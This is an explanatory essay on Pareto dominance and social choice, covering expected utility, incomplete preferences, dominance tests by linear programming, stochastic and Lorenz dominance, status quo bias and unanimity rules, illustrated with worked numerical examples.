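# Choosing a policy when the objective is disputed: Pareto dominance and social choice

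## Policies, objectives and the comparison with doing nothing

Pareto dominance is a standard for comparing policies without agreeing on what they are for. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good by every measure considered and better by at least one. The idea is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and is used mainly in welfare economics, the study of how policies affect people's well-being, but also in decision theory and political philosophy. A cautious way to apply it is to compare a policy with doing nothing. If a reform beats the status quo by every measure that anyone is prepared to defend, people can adopt it while still disagreeing about the measures.

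*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a water reservoir whose operator has to trade environmental, economic and social aims against one another. We need a few definitions from decision theory to work out how much can be said about the operator's plans without first deciding which aim matters most.

### Outcomes, policies and expected utility

An outcome is one way things may turn out, described in as much detail as anyone involved cares about. A policy is a plan of action. Nobody controls everything that follows from a plan, so decision theorists judge a policy by the probabilities it gives to outcomes. A mixture of plans is also a policy. For example, the decision-maker might draw lots, with a 30 per cent chance of following one plan and a 70 per cent chance of following another. Röpke and colleagues note that decision-makers often prefer plans with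 no random element, for reasons of safety, accountability or interpretability.

An objective, or utility function, gives each outcome a number, and better outcomes get higher numbers. To value a policy under an objective u, one multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. For a policy P that gives outcome x the probability P(x), the sum over all outcomes is

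EU(P) = Σ P(x) · u(x).

Economists call this the expected utility of the policy. Suppose a flood barrier has a 90 per cent chance of leading to an outcome worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of leading to one worth −20. Its expected utility is 9 − 2 = 7. The same arithmetic applies to mixtures of policies, so an even chance of a policy worth 7 and one worth 3 is worth 5.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, expected utility theory is the orthodox theory of rational choice under uncertainty. It is minimal in that it covers how a person's preferences and beliefs should fit together, but not which desires are appropriate. Two people can therefore both satisfy it and still want opposite things from the same reservoir.

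### A scale with no zero and no unit

Utility numbers record only how a person ranks policies, including risky ones, and many different sets of numbers record the same ranking. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, states that the numbers are unique only up to a positive affine transformation. If U represents a person's preferences, so does V = αU + β for any positive α and any β, because the change turns the expected utility of every policy from EU into α · EU + β, which preserves their order.

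The essay *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example with three possible states of the world, X, Y and Z. One function, u, assigns them 0, 1 and 3, and another, w, assigns them −1, 1 and 5. Since w = 2u − 1, the two functions express the same preferences. Under both, an even chance of X or Z has a higher expected value than Y for certain (1.5 to 1 under u, 2 to 1 under w), and the step from Y to Z is twice the step from X to Y. But X is zero under u and negative under w, and the step from X to Y is 1 under u and 2 under w. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same answer about which of two days was warmer but have different zero points and degrees of different sizes.

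Because the zero is free, one may place it wherever is convenient, and the convenient place here is doing nothing. Every other number then measures a gain or a loss against the status quo. Take three objectives, u1, u2 and u3, and two policies, A and B, with these expected utilities:

| | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Policy B | −1 | 3 | 1 |

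Adding up each row does not reliably show which policy is better, because the unit of each objective has not been fixed. In the current units, A totals 4 and B totals 3. Doubling every number under u2 doesn't change u2's ranking, but A then totals 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 and B totals −1 + 6 + 1 = 6, so B comes out ahead.

Comparing gains under different objectives therefore requires an assumption about how much a unit of one is worth in units of another. Economists have long disagreed over whether such an assumption can be justified when the objectives belong to different people. Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). The same entry reports Amartya Sen's contrary view that a planner ranking social alternatives may be justified in using comparable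 measures of welfare, and may even need them. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard using information richer than rankings as the most promising way to escape Arrow's negative conclusion. Whoever is right, the comparison needs a separate argument, because the utility functions do not provide one.

The signs in the table, unlike the sizes, don't depend on the choice of unit. The −1 under u2 is a loss in any unit, and whether a policy dominates doing nothing depends only on the signs.

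### Dominance, and the pairs it leaves uncompared

The objectives whose verdicts count form the admissible set, which some writers call a population of utility functions. In the example it contains u1, u2 and u3. Pareto dominance comes in three strengths, all relative to such a set:

- P *weakly* dominates Q when P has at least as much expected utility as Q under every admissible objective.
- P dominates Q, in the *ordinary* sense, when in addition P has more expected utility under at least one.
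- P *strictly* dominates Q when P has more under every one of them.

Röpke and colleagues illustrate the difference between ordinary and strict dominance with two policies that score (1, 2) and (1, 1) on two objectives. The policy with (1, 2) dominates the other, but not strictly, because they tie on the first objective.

The distinction matters when one of the policies is doing nothing. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that can alter what their users want. They call a system's policy "unambiguously desirable" when each of the user's possible reward functions values it at least as highly as inaction. This condition is weak dominance. Inaction always meets it, since it ties with itself, and Carroll and colleagues give examples in which no other policy does. Inaction does not dominate itself in the ordinary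 sense, because it is not better than itself under any objective. From here on, a policy passes the dominance test if it dominates doing nothing in the ordinary sense.

Policy A fails the test because of its loss under u2, and policy B because of its loss under u1. A loss under any one admissible objective is enough for a policy to fail. Doing nothing does not dominate A or B either, because both gain under u3 and each gains a good deal under one other objective. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so dominance does not rank any pair of the three options.

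A ranking with such gaps is incomplete. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, which extends John Harsanyi's theorem on weighted sums of utilities, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) explain that ranking policies by unanimity across a set of utility functions satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness. Completeness requires that any two policies be ranked or tied, and the unanimity ranking meets this requirement only if a single utility function would give the same ranking. Conversely, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) showed in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that any ranking of lotteries that satisfies the remaining axioms, even an incomplete one, corresponds to unanimity across some set of utility functions. The same mathematics may therefore describe a person who cannot rank every pair of policies and a committee that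 acts only when all its members agree.

In this framework, two policies are equally good only if they have the same expected utility under every admissible objective, so a gap in the ranking is not a tie. The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form of this reasoning, which Ruth Chang named the Small Improvement Argument.

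The same argument applies to the table. Suppose policy A+ gains 0.1 more than A under each objective, which gives 4.1, −0.9 and 1.1, so A+ is better than A under every objective. If A were exactly as good as doing nothing, A+ would have to be better than doing nothing, but it still loses 0.9 under u2 and fails the test. A and doing nothing are therefore not equally good but are instead incomparable by this standard. A decision-maker who treats them as tied has added a judgement that the admissible set does not support.

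Philosophers disagree about how to explain such gaps. Some think one option is better but we don't know which. Others attribute the gaps to the vagueness of words like "better", and Chang holds that the options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. We can apply the dominance test without settling this disagreement. In practice, the meaning of a gap depends more on what the objectives in the set are supposed to represent.

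### What an admissible set may stand for

On the oldest reading, the objectives are those of the people a policy affects, one per person. Unanimity then means that nobody expects to lose by their own standards and somebody expects to gain. Someone who expects to gain may still end up worse off, because a favourable gamble can go badly. When a policy fails this test, each person may still know how it compares with doing nothing, but the group has no agreed way to combine their answers.

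The objectives may instead be rival moral theories. One might count everyone's well-being equally, for example, while another gives extra weight to the worst off. Unanimity then means the policy is an improvement whichever theory is correct, so a person unsure between them can use the test just as a divided public can. However, a theory built on absolute prohibitions is hard to express as numbers for outcomes, so the test does not suit every theory equally.

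Experts sometimes agree on a formula but dispute one number in it, such as the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for arriving later. Each number that an expert defends gives a different objective, and unanimity means that the policy does better than doing nothing at every defended number. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a similar case in which the disputed number is a probability. Two politicians compare a reform with a status quo worth 0, and both regard any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 as plausible. Under the Pareto principle, the reform is at least as good for society as the status quo if its expected utility is at least 0 for each politician at every probability in that range. The paper then questions whether such agreement means much when the politicians differ in both tastes and beliefs, so unanimity over a disputed probability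 needs more care than unanimity over a disputed value.

Finally, the set may contain guesses at what one person wants. Unanimity then means that the policy helps this person whichever guess is right. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) considers a planner who knows only that a user's utility rises with each of several objectives. A policy dominated on those objectives can never give such a user higher utility than the policy that dominates it, and without further assumptions the planner can say nothing more about what all such users would prefer. A failed test means something different here than it does among people with separate interests, because the user's true goal may well rank the policy above or below doing nothing, and the planner does not know which.

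Carroll and colleagues study a variant in which the candidate objectives are the preferences that one person may come to have. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Her wishes are known at both times, but it is unclear which should prevail, so the case falls somewhere between uncertainty about one person's goal and a conflict between two people.

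The numbers in the table are the same on any of these readings. A gains 4 under u1 but does worse than doing nothing under u2, while B gains 3 under u2 but does worse than doing nothing under u1, so neither plan dominates doing nothing. The decision-maker can also draw lots between A and B, which creates new policies with their own expected utilities. Do any of these policies dominate doing nothing?

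## Testing whether a policy is better under every objective

Some of them do. Suppose the decision-maker follows A with probability p and B otherwise. The expected gains over doing nothing are then:

- under u1: 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1
- under u2: −p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 4p
- under u3: p + (1 − p) = 1

The gain under u1 is at least zero when p is 0.2 or more, and the gain under u2 is at least zero when p is 0.75 or less. The lottery therefore passes the dominance test for every share of A from 0.2 to 0.75. At p = 0.5 the gains are 1.5, 1 and 1, so an even chance of A or B is strictly better than doing nothing under all three objectives. The gain under u1 is zero at p = 0.2, and the gain under u2 is zero at p = 0.75, so at those two values the lottery passes only in the ordinary sense.

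Two policies that each fail the test can therefore pass it when combined in a lottery, because the gain from each makes up for the loss from the other. The agreement holds only before the draw, because if B is drawn, a person with objective u1 ends up 1 worse off than under the status quo.

### Searching for a passing mixture

With two policies one can find the range of p by hand. With fifty policies and thirty objectives one needs a linear programme, which is the problem of making a linear expression as large as possible subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves very large ones quickly. Write a(i, j) for the gain of policy j over doing nothing under objective i. The unknowns are the probabilities p(j) and one further number t:

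maximise t

subject to Σ p(j) · a(i, j) ≥ t for every objective i (summing over the policies j), with every p(j) ≥ 0 and Σ p(j) = 1.

Here t is the mixture's smallest gain across the objectives. Doing nothing is always an option, so the largest t is never negative. Some mixture is strictly better than doing nothing under every objective exactly when the largest t is positive. In the example, the largest t is 1, because no mixture can gain more than 1 under u3, and any share of A from 0.4 to 0.5 gains at least 1 under the other two objectives. Only the sign of the largest t matters, since the units are arbitrary.

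Testing for ordinary dominance takes a slightly different programme, which maximises the total of the gains while requiring each gain to be at least zero. A policy passes if that total is positive. In the example, the largest total is 3.75, at p = 0.75, where u2 gains nothing. The two programmes select different mixtures, but both show that passing mixtures exist, and choosing among those is a separate problem.

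### When no mixture passes

If B were a weaker plan that lost 5 under u1 and gained only 1 under each of u2 and u3, no mixture of A and B would avoid a loss under every objective. The mixture's gain would be 9p − 5 under u1, which is negative unless p, the share of A, is at least 5/9, and 1 − 2p under u2, which is negative unless p is at most 1/2.

A weighted sum shows this more quickly. With weights of 2 on u1, 9 on u2 and 0 on u3, Policy A scores 8 − 9 = −1, the weaker plan scores −10 + 9 = −1, and doing nothing scores 0. Every lottery between the two plans also scores −1. A lottery with a gain under every objective would score above zero, so no such lottery exists.

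Such a weighting can always be found when the search for a strictly better mixture fails. This is a theorem of the alternative, and versions of it go back to Paul Gordan in 1873. For any finite list of policies and objectives, exactly one of the following is true:

- some mixture of the policies is strictly better than doing nothing under every objective;
- some weighting of the objectives makes doing nothing at least as good as every policy.

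The two statements cannot both be true. A strictly better mixture has a positive weighted total under any weighting, but under the weighting in the second statement, each policy in the mixture has a weighted total of zero or less, so the mixture does too.

It remains to show that one of them must hold. Treat the gains of each mixture as a point, with one coordinate per objective. The points for all the mixtures form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Suppose no mixture gains under every objective. Then this set shares no point with the region where all coordinates are positive. That region is also convex, and a flat surface can separate any two convex sets that share no point. The surface gives weights w, not all zero, under which no attainable point scores higher than any point of the positive region. No weight can be negative, because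 increasing the corresponding coordinate of a positive point far enough would then bring its score below that of any attainable point. Finally, points in the positive region can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no attainable point scores above zero, which is the second statement.

The version for ordinary dominance requires every weight to be positive. A policy with gains of 1, 0 and 0 passes the dominance test, but it scores the same as doing nothing under a weighting that counts only u2. If all three weights are positive, the policy always scores higher than doing nothing.

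Such a weighting proves that the test has failed and shows one way of trading off the objectives under which no available policy improves on the status quo. It has no moral authority, and other weightings may favour A by a wide margin. Harsanyi's theorem gives reasons for adopting some weighted sum as a standard of social value, but it requires assumptions that the separation argument does not.

### From incomplete rankings back to sets of objectives

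The representation theorem mentioned earlier starts from a ranking with gaps and recovers a set of objectives, the reverse of the approach so far. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, suspected that something like this was possible. In a remark quoted by Dubra and colleagues, they said that dropping completeness leads to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they found this less satisfactory and did not develop it. Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment in 1962. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) reports that he doubted all the axioms of expected utility as descriptions of real people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

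Aumann's approach yields a single utility function that gives P a higher expected value than Q whenever P is better, but a higher expected value does not imply that P is better. In the running example, u1 + u2 + u3 is such a function. It agrees with dominance whenever dominance ranks two policies, but it also ranks A above doing nothing, 4 to 0, although dominance ranks neither above the other. The sum alone is not enough to identify which pairs dominance leaves unranked. In 1998, Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells obtained a representation that uses a set of functions. According to Dubra and colleagues, they relied on an extra technical condition that is hard to justify as a principle about preferences, and they left open when the functions would have the expected-utility form.

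Dubra and colleagues removed both difficulties for a large class of cases. Their theorem applies to a ranking of lotteries that is transitive, ranks every lottery as at least as good as itself, and satisfies two further axioms:

- *Independence*: if P is at least as good as Q, this remains so after one mixes both with the same share of any third lottery R.
- *Continuity*: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the lotteries that the two sequences approach.

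A ranking satisfies these conditions if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that P is at least as good as Q exactly when P's expected utility is at least as high as Q's under every function in U.

When there are finitely many outcomes, the reason is geometric, and Danan and colleagues state the key step as a lemma. Independence means that the preference between P and Q depends only on the difference P − Q, or how much probability moves between outcomes. The differences that count as improvements or ties form a cone, because adding two of them or scaling one up gives another. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the set of points that satisfy a collection of linear inequalities, and each inequality assigns one number to each outcome, as a utility function does. *Coalition preferences with independent prospects* also describes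 the utility functions geometrically, with an incomplete preference corresponding to a cone of utility vectors that shrinks to a single ray when the preference is complete.

Continuity excludes some views that people hold. In a lexicographic ranking, one objective has absolute priority and a second only breaks ties. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a safety objective that no gain in performance can outweigh. Suppose one plan is safer than the status quo by a margin ε but performs much worse. The lexicographic ranking prefers this plan for every positive ε, but prefers the status quo when ε is zero. No set of utility functions reproduces that jump, which is one reason absolute prohibitions fit the framework poorly.

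With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem depends on the assumptions made about them. Dubra and colleagues assume that the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as all sums of money between 0 and 1 million. They asked whether the same result holds for lotteries that give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, drawn from an arbitrary set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, shows that it does if the set is countable, meaning that its members could be listed, and can fail if it is uncountable. McCarthy and colleagues find the same boundary in a more abstract setting, using a weaker form of continuity. They also show that adding an axiom that limits how many incomparable scales of value the ranking can contain restores the result in many uncountable cases. None of these problems arise for a committee with finitely many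 possible outcomes.

### Why weighted sums change no verdict

The set U is not unique, because some objectives can be added to it without changing any verdict. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth objective, u1 + u2, perhaps as a compromise between two factions. An even chance of A or B gains 2.5 under it. If P does at least as well as Q under u1 and under u2, it also does at least as well under their sum, so the new objective cannot overturn any verdict. The same holds for any weighted sum with non-negative weights. Adding such an objective also cannot turn a failure into a pass in the ordinary sense, because a weighted sum can show a gain only if at least one of the objectives in it does.

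We can also use the argument to remove objectives. In the example, 4/11 of u1 plus 5/11 of u2 gives A a value of 16/11 − 5/11 = 1 and B a value of −4/11 + 15/11 = 1, the same values as u3. So u3 is redundant for choices among A, B, doing nothing and their mixtures, and the passing range stays at 0.2 to 0.75 without it.

Dubra and colleagues prove that the largest set of utility functions yielding the same ranking as U consists of all non-negative weighted sums of members of U, with arbitrary constants added, together with the limits of such functions. Two sets of continuous, bounded utility functions therefore yield the same ranking exactly when enlarging each in this way produces the same set. The limits are needed when the set is infinite. Danan and colleagues construct a case with one objective for each point of a disc and one separate objective. In this case, a further objective agrees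 with the others whenever they are unanimous, but it is a limit of weighted sums of them and not itself a weighted sum.

This matters when people dispute whose objectives belong in the set. A moderate whose objective is a weighted average of existing ones cannot block a policy that is better under all of those objectives. Adding an objective can change the verdict on some pair of policies only if it is not such an average.

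### Infinite sets: stochastic dominance and Lorenz curves

Redundancy also makes it possible to test agreement across infinitely many objectives. Suppose outcomes are sums of money, and the admissible set contains every utility function that never falls as money rises. Each of these functions is a limit of weighted sums of simple objectives of the form "end up with more than z", plus a constant, so it is enough to check the simple objectives.

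The result is first-order stochastic dominance. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) defines P as dominating Q in this sense if, for every threshold z, P is at least as likely as Q to exceed z. Equivalently, P's cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of ending up at or below each amount, is never above Q's.

We can shrink the set of objectives by including only those of people who also dislike risk. Their utility functions are concave, so each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. The simple objectives now have the form "money up to a cap of z". The resulting test is second-order stochastic dominance, which requires that, for every amount z, the area under P's cumulative distribution function up to z is no larger than the area under Q's. This test covers fewer objectives, so it can rank more pairs of policies.

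When several quantities are at stake, such as money and health, the two definitions of first-order dominance can give different answers. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines dominance as agreement among all non-decreasing utility functions. Rodriguez-Soto instead compares joint cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability that every quantity is at or below its threshold. Suppose one policy gives (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal chances, and another gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal chances. The first policy's joint distribution function is never higher than the second's and is sometimes lower, so the first policy dominates by Rodriguez-Soto's definition. But someone who cares only about the smaller of the two quantities gets 0 from the first policy and an average of 1/2 from the second. Comparing only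 joint distribution functions can therefore lead to choosing a policy that some reasonable user would reject.

Economists use the same mathematics to compare distributions of income. They treat an income distribution as the lottery faced by someone who is equally likely to be anybody in the population. Take a society of three people and two reforms:

| | Incomes | Poorest person | Poorest two together | All three together |
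|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10, 20, 60 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Redistribution | 15, 25, 50 | 15 | 40 | 90 |
| Growth | 11, 22, 90 | 11 | 33 | 123 |

A Lorenz curve shows what share of total income goes to the poorest x per cent of the population, for every x. Under the status quo the poorest person has 11 per cent of the total and the poorest two have 33 per cent. Redistribution raises these shares to 17 and 44 per cent. Anthony Atkinson showed in 1970 that, when average incomes are equal, the distribution with the higher Lorenz curve has at least as much total utility for every increasing concave utility function, provided the same function applies to everyone. People who disagree about how much inequality matters can therefore agree that redistribution is an improvement, as long as none of them likes inequality for its own sake.

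Growth changes the average, so Atkinson's result does not apply to it. Its Lorenz curve is lower than the status quo's, with shares of 9 and 27 per cent, even though everyone has more money. Anthony Shorrocks dealt with this in 1983 by multiplying the Lorenz curve by average income. For populations of the same size, this amounts to comparing the running totals in the last three columns of the table. Growth beats the status quo in every column, so it passes the test. A reform that lowers total income always fails, because the admissible set includes an evaluator who ranks policies by total income.

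Redistribution passes this test even though the richest person loses 10. The objectives in the set are rival ways of valuing the whole distribution, and none depends on who occupies which place in it. If the set contained each person's own interest instead, the richest person's loss alone would make the reform fail.

### Necessary and possible preference

When the objectives are guesses at what one person wants, the analyst can narrow the set by asking questions. Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński developed a method for this in 2008 that became known as robust ordinal regression. The person compares a few options that they know well. The analyst keeps every value function of a given form that fits the answers, and uses these functions to define two relations between options. P is *necessarily* preferred to Q if every remaining function assigns P at least as high a value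 as Q, and *possibly* preferred if at least one does. Necessary preference is weak dominance over the remaining functions. If the value functions depend linearly on unknown numbers, the analyst can settle each comparison with two linear programmes, which find the smallest and the largest advantage that P can have over Q.

Suppose the three objectives in the table are aspects of one person's goal, which is a weighted sum with unknown weights w1, w2 and w3. Before the person answers any questions, A is possibly preferred to doing nothing, and the reverse is also possible. The person then says A is at least as good as B, which means that 4w1 − w2 + w3 ≥ −w1 + 3w2 + w3, or 5w1 ≥ 4w2. Since w2 is therefore at most 1.25w1, the gain from A, 4w1 − w2 + w3, is at least 2.75w1 + w3, which is positive for every weighting that fits the answer. A is now necessarily preferred to doing nothing, and no lottery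 is required. B is still only possibly preferred to doing nothing, because a person who cares only about u1 would also choose A over B, and B is a loss for that person.

A single answer about which of two reforms is better has settled how one of them compares with the status quo. Using the answer this way would be illegitimate if the reforms affected people with separate interests, because one person's saying that A is better than B is no reason to ignore another person's loss.

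### Computing the undominated policies

One can compute the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no other policy dominates, instead of testing one policy against doing nothing. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps, do this when the rewards measure several things at once. Rodriguez-Soto describes the Pareto front and another main kind of solution, the *convex coverage set*, which contains at least one best policy for every weighting of the objectives and is often much smaller. Rodriguez-Soto's definition of the convex coverage set allows negative weights, which represent wanting less of a listed good, but only non-negative weights matter for dominance.

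The two kinds of solution differ most when the decision-maker refuses to draw lots. Röpke and colleagues point out that the front is convex if random policies are allowed but may bend inwards if they are not, and methods based on weighted sums then miss part of it. If we add to the running example a compromise plan that gains 0.5 under each objective, it is the only plan that passes the dominance test without a lottery, and so the only one everybody could accept. But a search that tries different weights would never find it, because no weighting makes it the best choice. Under any weights, A and B together score 3w1 + 2w2 + 2w3, more than twice the compromise's score of 0.5(w1 + w2 + w3), so at least one of them beats it.

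Röpke and colleagues avoid weighted sums by repeating a search much like the dominance test. Their algorithm picks a reference point and looks for a policy that strictly beats it on every objective. If the search succeeds, the algorithm discards everything the new policy dominates and everything strictly better than that policy, which must be unachievable. If the search fails, the algorithm rules out the region above the reference point. In their experiments, the method matched or outperformed methods that need stronger assumptions. However, the number of searches needed to guarantee a given precision can grow quickly with the number of objectives. If the desired precision divides each objective's range into ten steps, their formula gives at most 19 searches for two objectives, 271 for three and 40,951 for five.

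These fronts also usually compare policies by their average rewards, which can give a different ranking from average utility. Hayes and colleagues give an example with two lotteries. The first yields (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chances, and the second yields (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The user's utility is the sum of the squares of the two rewards. Averaging the rewards before applying the utility function favors the first lottery, 18 to 12.02. Applying the utility function to each result before averaging favors the second, 19.4 to 19. Averaging first suits a commuter who cares about typical travel time over many trips, to use Rodriguez-Soto's illustration, while a patient who will have a treatment only once should apply the utility function first. Expected utility, as defined at the start, always applies the utility function before averaging.

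Cai and colleagues look for policies that no other policy stochastically dominates. They prove that this set includes every policy that maximizes expected utility under any strictly increasing utility function, as well as every policy on the ordinary Pareto front. The set is larger than the Pareto front because ruling out a policy requires another policy to be better under more objectives.

Rodriguez-Soto's own results are about whether best policies exist. Even in a problem with finitely many states and actions, some strictly increasing utility functions have no best policy. Others have a best policy from each starting point but none that is best from all of them. In one example, the first stage yields (1, 0) and the second offers a choice between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The user wants to be near a target of (3.5, 20), measured by the worse of two weighted shortfalls. Choosing (2, 20) brings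 the total closer to the target when counting from the first stage, but choosing (3, 1) does when counting from the second. The dominance test is less demanding in this respect, because it needs only one policy that improves on doing nothing and can succeed when no best policy exists.

### How agreement becomes rarer

Adding objectives makes the test harder to pass, and a simple model shows roughly how much harder. Suppose the decision-maker can adjust a policy along d independent dimensions, such as five tax rates, and considers only small changes from the status quo. Each objective has a gradient, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest. A change improves an objective if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with that objective's gradient. A change that improves all n objectives is a common improvement.

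If the gradients point in random directions, a theorem that J. G. Wendel published in 1962 gives the probability that some common improvement exists:

P(n, d) = [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For ten objectives and five dimensions the sum is 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 = 256, and dividing by 2⁹ = 512 gives 1/2. For twenty objectives it is 5,036 divided by 524,288, or about 0.01.

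| Number of objectives | 5 policy dimensions | 10 policy dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The formula comes from counting regions in the space of possible changes. For each objective, the changes that leave it unaffected form a flat surface through the status quo. The n surfaces divide the space into regions, and the number of regions is twice the sum in the formula. All changes within a region raise the same objectives and lower the rest, and each region has a different pattern of raised and lowered objectives. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and under the model's symmetry the pattern in which every objective rises is as likely to appear as any other. The probability that some change raises every objective is therefore the number of regions divided by 2ⁿ.

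The table is an illustration, not an estimate for any real dispute. It assumes that the gradients are independent, that each is as likely to point in one direction as in the exact opposite, that they do not line up by coincidence, and that small changes are possible in every direction. Real objectives often violate the first two assumptions. Most people want less disease and fewer power cuts, and shared interests like these make common improvements more likely than the table suggests. Common improvements are less likely when two parties define themselves by opposing each other.

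In the table, twenty objectives have almost no chance of a common improvement when only five things can change, and an even chance when ten can. Negotiators use this when they combine several issues in one package, since a group that loses on one item can gain on another. But if past negotiators already adopted every change that suited everybody, any small change from the present arrangement that helps one objective hurts another, however many things can change.

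## What counts as doing nothing, and why it gets special standing

The dominance test gives the status quo an advantage that no other option has. If neither of two plans dominates the other, the test leaves the choice between them open, but if neither a plan nor the status quo dominates the other, the status quo stays. Anyone who uses the test this way needs a reason for treating the two cases differently and needs to know what would happen if nobody acted.

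### Keeping the default when preferences are incomplete

Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated in 1986, builds a theory of individual choice on this asymmetry. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's decision-maker has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set.

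Suppose someone thinks that the probability of a dry summer lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet that wins 1 if the summer is dry and loses 1 otherwise has an expected value between −0.2 and 0.2, so the person does not prefer it to abstaining. The opposite bet has the same range, so the person does not prefer that either. If the bet wins 2 when the summer is dry and loses 1 otherwise, its expected value is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the person takes it. Each probability in the range corresponds to an objective in the earlier examples, and the preference is strict dominance.

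Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people give up the status quo only for something they prefer to it. He says that inertia is "not a consequence of rationality", but argues that a rational person may satisfy the assumption.

One argument for inertia is that it stops people from making a series of swaps that leaves them worse off. Policy A+ is slightly better than A under every objective, but neither is comparable with doing nothing. A person without inertia might swap A+ for doing nothing, then swap doing nothing for A, and end up worse off under all three objectives. Inertia blocks both swaps. But a person could also avoid the loss by remembering that A+ had been available and refusing A, so the argument shows only that inertia is one way to avoid it.

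Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, derived a similar rule from conditions on the choices a person makes with and without a status quo. They showed that anyone whose choices meet these conditions behaves as if they had a list of utility functions and a formula for combining them. Without a status quo, the person picks the option with the highest combined score. If there is a status quo, the person picks the highest-scoring option among those that dominate it, and keeps the status quo if none do.

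Suppose the formula adds up the three numbers in the running example, and the person cannot choose at random. With no starting option, the person chooses A, whose total is 4, compared with 3 for B and 0 for doing nothing. A person who starts from doing nothing stays there, because A is worse by 1 under u2. A person who starts from B also stays, because A is worse than B by 4 under u2. The person therefore keeps whichever of the three options they start from, even doing nothing, which has the lowest total.

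Status quo bias does not prove that a person has several objectives. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) derives it from a more general model, which assumes only that what people already have limits which alternatives they will choose from.

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser's *Status quo bias in decision making* (1988) reports experiments in which people stuck with the status quo disproportionately often, and finds the same pattern in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. This does not show that people should favour the status quo, but Gilboa and Wang's *On Deciding When to Decide* (2017) argues that doing so can be sensible because somebody's choice of a default may carry information. An employee who does not know how much to pay into a pension might do well to accept the standard contribution, if the administrators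 set it at the level most people choose. However, following defaults can also lead everyone to copy a poor choice, and Gilboa and Wang's reason applies only to defaults that somebody chose with care, which excludes many situations that policy is meant to change.

### The political case for unanimity, and Rae's reply

When the objectives belong to different people, the dominance test amounts to a rule of unanimous consent. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed a similar rule for parliaments, which would vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and require nearly unanimous approval. If the spending is worth more than it costs, some division of the taxes should leave everyone better off, so if no division wins consent, the spending is probably not worth its cost.

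James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "The Rule of Unanimity", they observe that economists had written much about the costs that private decisions impose on other people but little about the costs that collective decisions impose. Their example is an oil field with many owners, each of whom drills too fast because the others do. An owner with unusually modern equipment has good reason to want a common limit on drilling. But if a majority sets the quotas, it may choose ones that suit older equipment, which would replace the cost of the others' overdrilling with a cost imposed by the majority. Only a rule that requires everyone's consent removes this risk.

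A measure that harms some people can still win unanimous support if those who gain compensate those who lose. When a factory's smoke damages nearby houses, for example, Buchanan and Tullock suggest taxing the householders to pay for equipment that removes the smoke. They conclude that if bargaining costs nothing and nobody can devise a scheme that all parties accept, the damage is only apparent.

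That conclusion depends heavily on the default. The householders pay because the smoke is already there. Suppose the equipment costs 60, and the householders would demand 100 to put up with the smoke but can raise only 50 between them. Under a unanimity rule, if smoke is the default, no scheme passes and the smoke continues. If clean air is the default, the same rule means the factory would have to pay the householders 100 to avoid spending 60 on equipment, so the air stays clean.

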